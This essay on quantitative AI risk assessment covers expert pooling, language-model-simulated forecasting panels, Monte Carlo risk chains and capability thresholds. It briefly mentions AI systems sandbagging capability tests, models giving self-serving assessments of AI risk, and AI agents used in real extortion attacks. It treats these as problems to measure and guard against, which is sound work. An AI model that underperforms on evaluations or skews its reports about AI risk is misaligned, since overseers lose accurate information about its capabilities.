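| Mean | 2.3% | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.49% | 0.13% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert's answer, and lowering the lowest answer barely changes it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both, but a single answer of 0% makes it zero whatever the other experts answer.

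If a decision maker thinks the five experts are equally likely to be right, the mean is the probability to use, because it averages the chance of the event over who might be right. The median is safer if the 10% could be a misreading or a typing error, but it is a bad choice if the expert who gave that answer knows something the others don't. Organisers should find out why an answer is extreme before they use a rule that ignores it. They should choose the rule before they see the answers, because otherwise a company whose panel gave these five answers could choose between reporting 2.3% and 0.3%.

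All three rules produce a figure between the lowest and highest answers, but experts with separate evidence can justify a figure outside that range. Suppose two calibrated experts both started from a baseline of 0.1%, and each found evidence that raised their estimate to 1%. In Kahn's model, the combined probability is 1% if they found the same evidence, about 2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and about 9% if their evidence was independent. In his simulations, simple averaging did clearly worse than his method when the experts were independent, and about as well when the correlation was 0.5. He tested his method on simulated experts and medical data, not on panels of people, and the simulated events had a 50% base rate. Most people on an AI risk panel have read the same papers, so averaging their answers is probably less inaccurate than it would be in the independent example.

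### Disagreement and uncertainty

Averaging the probabilities of the two experts who disagreed about the attack gives a very wide distribution, even though each expert was fairly sure. The variance of an equally weighted combination is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. With the lognormal beliefs used above, disagreement accounts for about 90% of the total. If both experts had instead given 1% to 40%, the combined interval would be much the same, but all of the variance would come from doubts they shared. New evidence would be the main way to reduce shared doubts. Where confident experts disagree, it would take less work to start by asking whether they read the question differently or which assumption they disagree on.

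Charts of survey results often show a third kind of range, which measures the survey's precision rather than the experts' disagreement or their own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk chart, for example, the black lines show only how precisely the survey measured the panel's median. A reader could easily mistake them for the range in which the risk probably lies.

Suppose 46 experts give a median of 0.3%, the middle half of their answers lies between 0.03% and 3%, and the answers are roughly lognormal. The 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about 0.09% to 1%. With 4,600 such experts, it would shrink to between 0.27% and 0.34%, although the experts would disagree as much as before and nobody would have learned anything about epidemics. A regulator who read the narrower range as uncertainty about the risk would conclude that the risk was almost certainly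 below 0.5%, even though more than 40% of the experts had given a higher figure. Organisers can prevent this mistake by plotting each expert's median and 90% interval alongside the combined distribution.

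## Using language models in place of a human panel

SaferAI's full procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, and its study of cyberattacks covers nine scenarios with thousands of estimates. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine accepted, and they covered a single scenario. It used a language model to simulate the experts for the rest. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the nine experts' study with a simulated panel in 11 minutes for about $11. At that price, researchers can also rerun the panel whenever a new AI model appears or someone rewrites a question.

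### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI writes profiles of imaginary experts and has the language model answer as each one. One profile describes the leader of a "red team", which attacks large companies at their request to test their defences. Murray and colleagues use five detailed profiles, all in cybersecurity. For each profile, they first give the model an analysis prompt, in which they show it a benchmark task and ask what skills the task requires and how much a system with those skills would help an attacker. In a second, estimation prompt, they ask for the lowest and highest plausible values, tell the model to check its first assessment for over- and underconfidence, and ask whether the implied improvement is realistic. SaferAI averages the five answers.

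Murray and colleagues ran four tests. In the first, the model estimated from task descriptions how long each Cybench task had taken the fastest human team, and its answers reflected the tasks' difficulty. In the second, its estimates of uplift rose as the tasks got harder. In the third, the estimates moved in the expected direction when the organisers changed the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences. In the fourth, the model closely matched one of the two groups in the Cybench pilot. A further check used AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The uplift estimates based on the two benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

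The first three tests and the consistency check can expose incoherent answers but not a consistent error, so a model could pass them all even if all its uplift estimates were twice as high as they should be. When Murray and colleagues later compared the simulated panel with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario, the simulated panel also gave some incoherent answers. For some quantities, its figure was lower for a harder task. SaferAI suggests that the model may have judged difficulty better than the official ranking did, or that the human experts, who saw all the tasks together, felt they should raise their estimate for each harder task.

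In that comparison, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the risk model multiplies the estimates together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. SaferAI warns that its simulated totals may be systematically too low. The other eight scenarios had no human panel for comparison, although one cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones.

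### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz run the whole Delphi procedure with language models. Five personas, adapted from SaferAI's for questions about cyberattacks, act as the experts, and a mediator model summarises their answers and reasons between rounds.

Nobody can observe the true values of the quantities such a panel estimates, so Lorenz and Fritz check the method against tests that any reliable estimator would pass. The method should predict similar quantities whose values are known, and it should predict more accurately when it has relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence.

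The first test used AI systems' published success rates on three hacking benchmarks. The panel estimated each result after seeing only the others. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The correlation between estimates and results was between 0.91 and 0.98. Memory doesn't seem to explain this accuracy, because the models missed by 13 to 19 points when they had to recall the Cybench results without seeing the others.

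For the second test, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks. On Cybench and CyberGym, the correlation fell slightly below zero, and most of it returned once the panel knew which AI systems it was judging. The panels were therefore relying mainly on knowledge of which systems are stronger. That knowledge is useful, but predicting benchmark results is much easier than predicting what criminals will do with those systems, and the panel had many neighbouring results to guide it. The correlation of about 0.96 on BountyBench also overstates the panel's skill, because the AI systems there rarely detected flaws but often repaired them, and knowing this alone would produce much of the correlation. Within a single type of task, the correlation averaged 0.71.

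### The automated risk outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The institute asks four leading AI models for the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, over periods from six months to the end of the century. It picks the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, with at most one per model family. It publishes each model's forecast and their unweighted median.

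The table compares the medians of 10 September 2026 with those of the institute's human experts, who had answered similar questions in May and June:

| Probability of a catastrophe | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

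The four forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Differences in question wording may explain part of the gap between models and people. AIRO asks about catastrophes of which AI was the "proximate cause". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the human survey asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI".

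AIRO also examines how the models' risk estimates depend on AI capability. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if progress is faster or slower than it forecast. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

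The institute's main argument for trusting these forecasts is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. It claims only that this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available, and it calls its forecasts under different policies preliminary. This caution is right because success on questions that resolve soon is weak evidence that AI can forecast a catastrophe by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that when the institute tested conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), the AI models of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. SaferAI's questions about hypothetical AI systems are also conditional. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than the best humans at such questions.

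*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay co-written by an adviser to the institute's human panel, objects that no validated method produces estimates of AI's risk to human survival. The objection also applies to AIRO's forecasts of the largest catastrophes, but it is weaker against its forecasts of smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people can observe smaller losses and might learn something about the larger risks from them. He also reports an estimate of less than 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, down from 6% at the launch a few weeks earlier. The change could reflect news, different models or chance variation in the models' answers, and users of the dashboard need to know which.

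### Hit rates of the models' ranges

In the tests with hidden benchmark results, each of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts gave a best estimate and a plausible range. The ranges contained the true result in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. As 90% credible intervals, they would be too narrow on every benchmark. If the errors were roughly normal, the ranges would need to be 1.3 times as wide on the best benchmark and 3.2 times as wide on the worst to reach 90% coverage, so no single correction would work for both.

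Lorenz and Fritz describe the panels' best estimates, not their ranges, as well calibrated. When a panel predicted that AI systems would solve about 40% of the tasks, the systems solved about 40%. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. A panel can do well on this measure and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

The conditions were also favourable, because the panel was estimating a known kind of quantity from many similar results. There is even less reason to accept a model's range as stated for an attack with no precedent.

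### One model in five roles

Five personas that run on one model share its training and most of its mistakes. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, compared with 4.8 for the same persona on different models. If these differences are roughly normal, the correlation between personas on one model is about 0.8, and five of them are as informative as about 1.2 independent experts. This overstates how informative they are, because it ignores mistakes that both models make.

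The personas seem to matter little. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the Cybench pilot with five identical superforecasters in place of the five security experts, the estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points on average. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar problem. According to the institute's experts, a model asked to adopt the views of people who expect rapid AI progress just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply.

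Sharing reasons made the panels even more uniform. After the mediator's summary, personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4 points. In one case the summary also spread a mistake. The question about ransoms listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays. The organisers wanted the payment when victims pay, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth persona on Claude Opus 4.1 had read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but it cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier.

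Lorenz and Fritz reply that they could find and fix this fault by inspecting the models' reasoning and rewording the question. When they ran it again, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. This is an advantage over a human panel, which is hard to reconvene. But the Claude personas never mentioned the multiplication in their written reasons. It appeared only in their longer reasoning records, so organisers should keep those as well.

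The choice of model can matter far more than a few percentage points. These are the final medians for the most capable hypothetical AI in the ransomware study:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (the product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

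Claude's total is about 19 times GPT's. Both models listed mostly the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market for ransomware, so their reasons don't explain the gap. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating first-round differences and disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, rather than the spread of final answers. An organiser who runs only one model would miss the largest disagreement. AIRO uses several models, but the four at its launch came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

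### Agreement with which humans?

SaferAI's simulated panel produced the same argument as Group B, the group with the lower estimates in the Cybench pilot, that solving isolated hacking puzzles would not help much in a real attack. The estimates from Lorenz and Fritz's panels were closer to Group A's. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 points and the Claude panel by 13, while the two human groups were 17 points apart. Simulated panels can therefore give quite different answers that each have some human support, even though at least one of the human groups must be badly wrong.

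The models may also miss things that people notice. On Unbreakable, the Cybench task that seemed more tedious than hard, the simulated panels gave the attackers a 51% to 61% chance of success, while the humans gave them 30% to 39%. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the task's misleadingly long solve time may explain the gap.

Both teams of developers accept that estimates can agree and still be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz argue that any method, including a human panel, can offer only indirect evidence for quantities nobody can observe. SaferAI wants to publish predictions before new studies of human uplift report their results. It already has one prediction that outsiders could check. One of its risk models predicts that if AI learns to solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise, and the rise should be large enough for security firms to notice. However, AI and crime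 are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to prove that AI caused the rise.

Organisers can also give seed questions to a simulated panel, as they would to a human one. The answers must have appeared after the model's training data ended, because otherwise a good score may only show that the data included them.

### Judging their own kind

A language model that estimates how much AI helps attackers is assessing systems like itself. A developer that uses its own model has trained both the product and its assessor, and that training could have made the model's statements about AI too reassuring, even if nobody intended it.

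The published estimates show no consistent bias of this sort. AIRO's models give higher risk estimates than the human experts, especially for AI. Their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 70% of their estimate for all causes, compared with just under half for the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher estimates of the number of ransomware attacks than the humans did, while SaferAI's panel, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave lower ones. But these comparisons can't rule out a bias, because the human estimates may be wrong too.

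There is better evidence that language models misjudge AI systems that are more capable than the ones they know about. GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024, so it depends on the organisers for information about anything newer. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests on CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden AI system had outperformed every system the panel was shown. A developer assessing its most capable model is in the same position. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Replacing the people on a panel with models therefore doesn't remove the error that led experts to predict high test scores years later than they arrived.

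Organisers can test a language model for favouritism by asking it the same question about its developer's model, a rival's model and an unnamed system, all with identical test results. If its risk estimate changes with the name, they should not use it as an assessor.

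## From intervals to a risk estimate and a threshold

A panel, human or simulated, produces separate intervals for the number of attackers, their chance of success at each stage and the harm they do, but a regulator needs one figure to compare with a limit. To get it, analysts multiply these uncertain quantities and then choose which point of the resulting distribution to use. How they do either step can reverse the regulator's decision, even if everyone accepts the panel's answers.

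### From stages to a yearly risk

Suppose one group attacks a city's power grid once a year. To succeed, it must get into the power company's network, gain wider access, reach the control systems and cut the power. For each of these four stages, the panel's median estimate of the chance of success, given success in the earlier stages, is 0.3, and its 95% quantile is 0.6. Multiplying the four medians gives an annual risk of 0.81%.

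Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to find the range around that figure. The computer might first draw probabilities of 0.25, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.22 for the four stages, which multiply to a risk of 0.68%. The next four might be 0.38, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.27, which give 1.9%. After thousands of repetitions, the analysts sort the products and read off the median and other quantiles.

If the group made ten independent attempts a year, each with a 0.81% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.0081)^10, or about 7.8%. If each success did $200 million of damage, the expected damage would be 10 × 0.0081 × $200 million, or $16.2 million a year. This is an average over many years. About 92 years in 100 would have no damage, and the others would have at least $200 million.

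SaferAI's simulation, which Murray and colleagues describe in their methodology paper, produces a range for the expected (long-run average) damage. The experts think this average has a 5% chance of exceeding the range's 95% quantile, but the worst year in twenty could cause far more damage. To show how bad a single year could be, the simulation would need a second random draw in each run to determine whether the attacks succeed. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension but left it out to keep the model simple.

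Attackers often have more than one way to complete a stage, and the analysts have to decide whether an attacker can try them all. For example, a group might get stolen data out through a hidden network channel, with a 60% chance of success, or through an insider, with a 30% chance. If it can try both independently, its chance of getting the data out is 72%. If using one would expose the other, it has to choose, and its chance is at most 60%.

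### When errors move together

The range around 0.81% depends on whether the panel's errors at the four stages are related. If they are independent, an estimate that is too low at one stage will often be offset by one that is too high at another. If the panel has underestimated attackers' skill in general, all four estimates are too low. With lognormal curves, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Median | Mean | 95% quantile |
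|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.81% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.81% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| 1 (move together) | 0.81% | 3.4% | 13% |

At each of the four stages, the 95% quantile is twice the median. If the errors move together, the four factors of two multiply to 16, and the 95% quantile of the overall risk is 16 × 0.81%, or 13%. If the errors are independent, the spread on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of stages, so four stages have twice the spread of one. The factor is then 2², or 4, and the 95% quantile is 3.2%.

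The median is the same in every row, so reporting only the median hides how the rows differ. It is also a mistake to treat the product of the four intervals' upper ends, 13%, as a 95% quantile. If the errors are independent, the chance that the risk is at least 13% is only about 1 in 2,000.

SaferAI accounts for part of the dependence by drawing every quantity in a run from the same expert. Suppose one expert puts every stage at 0.2 and another puts every stage at 0.4. Their risk estimates are 0.16% and 2.56%, which average 1.36%. If the computer picked an expert separately for each stage, the average would be 0.81%, because most runs would mix low answers with high ones.

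Within one expert's answers, however, SaferAI draws each quantity independently, which assumes that an expert who is wrong about one stage is no more likely to be wrong about the next. SaferAI calls this a limiting assumption in the discussion under its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Analysts could use a copula, a function that makes quantities rise and fall together without changing their individual distributions. But experts would have to estimate its parameters too, and SaferAI isn't sure that the gain would outweigh the harm from poor estimates. A simpler precaution is to run the simulation twice, once with independent errors and once with errors that move together, and publish both results. If both results are on the same side of the limit, analysts don't need to estimate the correlation.

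The estimates for every scenario start from a test of what the AI system can do, so an error in that test could affect them all. The test may understate the system's abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately did badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other quantity in their models if they included it. For now, they assume that the test results are accurate.

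Analysts can represent shared causes directly in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. SaferAI's models have this form, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks as a basis for cyber thresholds. Suppose a panel thinks a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak at writing deceptive messages. The annual risk is 2% if it is strong and 0.4% if it is weak, so the overall risk is 1.2%. A strong model passes a certain test 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is strong rises to 75% and the risk to 1.6%. If it fails, the chance falls to 12.5% and the risk to 0.6%. With a limit of 1%, the risk is too high if the model passes and acceptable if it fails, and the panel doesn't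 have to meet again. If the model's strength affects several stages, the network also makes their chances of success rise and fall together.

Someone still has to supply the 90% and 30% figures and keep them current. Jackson and colleagues describe how a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. A network built on the first case would have needed new figures within the year.

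Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, and criticize many existing ones for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. For example, Amazon's cyber threshold refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, but doesn't specify how much uplift is material. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive threshold, however. They illustrate their method with phishing, which is only one way into a network, so a company that adopts it still has to model the other ways in and choose the threshold.

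### Which figure to compare with the limit

Suppose a regulator will accept an annual risk of at most 1%. A panel has estimated the risk at four levels of capability, A to D, and each estimate has a lognormal 90% interval that runs from a third of the median to three times the median. The mean is then 1.25 times the median:

| Capability level | Median | Mean | 95% quantile | Chance that the true risk is above 1% |
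|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 0.375% | 0.9% | 4% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.625% | 1.5% | 15% |
| C | 0.9% | 1.125% | 2.7% | 44% |
| D | 1.5% | 1.875% | 4.5% | 73% |

The median first exceeds 1% at level D, the mean at level C and the 95% quantile at level B. The regulator could therefore set the capability threshold at B, C or D, depending on which statistic it uses, without changing the risk threshold or the panel's answers.

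If the limit applies to the probability of an event, the mean is the natural figure to compare with it, because the mean is the panel's overall probability of the event. If the regulator approved 1,000 separate systems at level C, and the panel's errors about them were unrelated, it should expect about 11 attacks a year, not nine. The median doesn't reflect how far the risk might exceed the limit.

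A regulator can also start from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a system whose true risk is above the limit is k times as bad as holding back one whose risk is below it. Holding a system back is then better when the probability that its risk is above the limit exceeds 1/(1 + k). A regulator who uses the median treats the two mistakes as equally bad, since k = 1 gives a cut-off of 50%. One who uses the 95% quantile has a cut-off of 5%, which treats a mistaken release as 19 times as bad as a mistaken delay. At level B, holding back is better if a mistaken release is at least six times as bad as a mistaken delay. That ratio seems modest for an epidemic, and perhaps high for a wave of fraud that the developer could stop by withdrawing the system.

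But a regulator who set the threshold at 1% because mistaken releases are so harmful has already allowed for that harm, and would count it twice by also using the 95% quantile. With these intervals, keeping the 95% quantile below 1% means keeping the median below 0.33%. The panel also knows least about the 95% quantile, which depends heavily on which curve the analysts fit.

The mean also has the second weakness, but to a lesser degree. It still seems the best default for the main comparison, with the 95% quantile published beside it. When the mean is below the limit and the 95% quantile is above it, as at level B, the regulator could allow a limited release that the developer can reverse, and ask for more evidence before a full one. As with the pooling rule, the regulator should announce which statistic it will compare with the limit before the panel answers, because a developer with a system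 at level C has a reason to argue for the median.

### Estimates for cyberattacks and bioterrorism

SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, published in December 2025, are the most detailed attempt so far to carry out the whole calculation. Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline in seven of the nine models. The estimates were much higher for an imagined system that could solve every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. However, a language model estimated the effect of AI in eight of the nine scenarios. A human panel estimated it in the ninth, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

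In that ninth scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, the estimated damage depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores. SaferAI suggests that BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic, so they give experts more information. A developer that set its capability threshold on Cybench would be using the less informative benchmark.

SaferAI also used the model to find where attacks fail most often. It compares the stages on a logarithmic scale, so three stages with chances of success of 80%, 50% and 20% would account for 9%, 27% and 64% of an attack's difficulty. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving through the network. With the AI of late 2025, the reverse was true. Such comparisons may hold even when the total is badly wrong, because an error that affects every stage equally doesn't change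 their order.

The bioterrorism estimate comes from Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research institute. It concerns individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* exists as a PDF and as a summary on GovAI's website, and the two give different figures. In the table, brackets show 90% intervals:

| Version | Annual probability, baseline | Annual probability with AI | Extra expected deaths a year |
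|---|---|---|---|
| PDF, Righetti's estimate | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 13%) | 12,000 |
| PDF, reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | about 6,000 |
| Web summary | 0.1% | 0.6% | about 10,000 |

The web summary presents 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, but in the PDF they are the medians of the 11 reviewers' estimates. The summary's figure for deaths matches neither row of the PDF, so it may come from another draft. The PDF also values a death at about $8 million (12,000 deaths equated with about $100 billion), while the summary values it at $12 million (10,000 deaths equated with $120 billion). Anyone who uses these numbers to set a threshold should say which version they came from.

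Righetti multiplies the number of people in three groups by the share who could make a virus, the share who would carry out the operation without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. He then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths. In the AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus rises from 1% to 11%, and the share of them who would try doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. A laboratory trial could test the first change, but the second change is a judgement about motives. Using the model's central values, removing the assumed rise in willingness would cut the estimate with AI by 40% to 50%.

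These intervals are much wider than those for levels A to D, so the choice between median and mean matters more. The central figures in the PDF appear to be medians. If Righetti's beliefs are roughly lognormal, the means are about 0.35% for the baseline and 2.6% with AI. For a regulator who would accept an increase of at most one percentage point a year, the increase is just within the limit if calculated from the medians (0.9 points) but exceeds it if calculated from the means (about 2.3 points).

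The PDF instead compares the extra risk with the $100 billion definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework, and concludes that the risk would meet it. But that definition concerns the size of a harm, while Righetti's $100 billion is an expected yearly loss, an average that includes many years without an epidemic. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, his central figure, would cost about $20 trillion at the PDF's value per death. It would count as severe harm however unlikely it was, so the definition can't be used to judge whether its probability is acceptable.

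Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, which is mildly reassuring, though reading his report may have drawn them towards his figures. Each end of the reviewers' interval in the table is the median of their answers, so the interval leaves out much of their disagreement.

### Missing paths and fat tails

Both models cover only selected paths to harm. Righetti excludes anthrax and attacks by states, and his main estimate assumes that AI doesn't help attackers find new viruses. If it does, his estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. SaferAI picked nine scenarios out of hundreds of combinations, and within each one it assumes no chance of success by any route outside the model. Risk analysts normally add a small "leak" probability for such routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge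 that this probability matters but omit it for simplicity.

This affects the limit as well as the estimate. Suppose the blackout scenario behind levels A to D makes up a fifth of the cyber risk that the regulator wants to keep below 1%. The scenario's share of the limit is then 0.2%, which even level A exceeds, with a median of 0.3%. To set a threshold from their models, Murray and colleagues would work out how a scenario relates to the broader category it represents, and use that to translate the general limit into one for the scenario. But their methodology paper doesn't explain how to measure a scenario's share of the total.

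SaferAI's models also leave out the feedback effects that Fabien Roger described. Ignoring the extra attackers that a profitable attack would draw makes the estimate too low, while ignoring better defences makes it too high, especially as defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. It's hard to tell which error is larger. A wider interval around the modelled paths would not correct for these errors, because the experts answered questions only about those paths.

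Experts can misjudge the average loss even when the path is right. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $5 million each and the last costs $20 billion. The average is about $25 million, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will answer $5 million. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases make up much of the total loss.

SaferAI's choice of curve makes this harder to fix. For quantities such as damage it uses the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and whose mean is:

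(a + 4m + b) / 6

With values of $1 million, $5 million and $45 million, the mean is $11 million, and damage per attack cannot exceed $45 million in any simulation run. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably understates total risk when losses are fat-tailed, and advise modelling extreme cases separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this for malicious software that spreads by itself from machine to machine, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It estimates attackers' capability and willingness, and the resulting damage.

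### Asking for the catastrophe directly

Experts can also skip the stages and estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, which lets them allow for paths that no analyst thought to model. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts that ran from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

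For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no further measures. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. At a constant rate, that is about 2.1% a year. Even with safeguards, the lowest figure for any of the 24 risks is 5%, or about 1% a year, so every risk would meet or exceed a regulator's 1% annual limit. A government could cite these figures in favour of stricter rules, but because none is tied to a test score, a developer couldn't use them to decide which of its models needs more safeguards.

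The figures are also a weak basis for the claim about tolerability. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and the panel's means as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web summary of the study, omits these cautions in a headline that states that the 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also report that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. But an estimate ten times lower than 10% over five years would be about 0.2% a year, which is comfortably below a 1% limit.

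The response format may have raised the answers. Someone with no firm view who spread the points evenly over the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest means in the study. The experts may not have done this, but asking some of them for only the probability of catastrophe, on an odds scale, would have been a useful check.

The top level also combines very different harms. At the value per death in the bioterrorism PDF, $100 billion equals about 12,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. A regulator therefore can't tell how much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks refers to mass death and how much to expensive computer crime. The scale also had no level for an expert who expected losses of $50 billion, because the level below catastrophic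 ended at $10 billion.

Adding up the 24 figures would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe either, because that chance depends on how the risks are correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the catastrophes were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Shared causes therefore lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, whereas shared errors raise the upper end of the estimate for a chain of stages. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

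## How narrow intervals distort decisions

In the threshold example, a regulator compared the panel's mean with a limit of 1% a year, released levels A and B, and stopped level C. That decision assumed the panel's 90% intervals were accurate. In laboratory studies, such intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time.

### The widened interval

Level A has a median of 0.3% and a stated 90% interval from 0.1% to 0.9%. Taken at face value, this implies a mean of about 0.38% and about a 4% chance that the true risk exceeds 1%. But if intervals like this one contain the truth only half the time, it should be treated as a 50% interval. Assuming the same lognormal shape, the 90% interval then runs from about 0.02% to 4.4%, the mean is about 1.1%, and the chance that the risk exceeds 1% is about 23%. The regulator's rule now stops the model at level A instead of level C, even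 though the median is the same.

The table shows what happens in between:

| Hit rate of stated 90% intervals | Corrected 90% interval | Mean | Chance that the risk is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% to 0.9% | 0.38% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.07% to 1.2% | 0.43% | 8% |
| 70% | 0.05% to 1.7% | 0.53% | 13% |
| 60% | 0.04% to 2.6% | 0.70% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.02% to 4.4% | 1.1% | 23% |

The threshold moves from C to B when the hit rate falls below about 65%, and from B to A when it falls below about 52%. A regulator who uses the 95% quantile would already stop level A at a hit rate of about 87%, while one who uses the median would never notice that the intervals are too narrow.

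However, the mean of 1.1% is sensitive to the upper tail of the widened curve. About 30% of the mean comes from annual risks above 10%, which together have a probability of only 1.6% under that curve. If the experts could rule out such high risks, the mean would fall to about 0.8% and level A would pass. Organisers who widen an interval should therefore have the panel check the new curve, as they would with a fitted one.

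Stretching every interval by the same factor also assumes that every estimate is equally overprecise. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe a curve that lets the degree of overprecision vary. They treat the true standard deviation as the stated one multiplied by a random factor of at least one, and a parameter u determines how large that factor tends to be. When u is zero, the curve is normal and 5% of errors exceed two stated standard deviations. That share rises to about 25% when u is one, which roughly fits past physical and environmental measurements, and to almost half when u is three, which fits projections of population and energy use.

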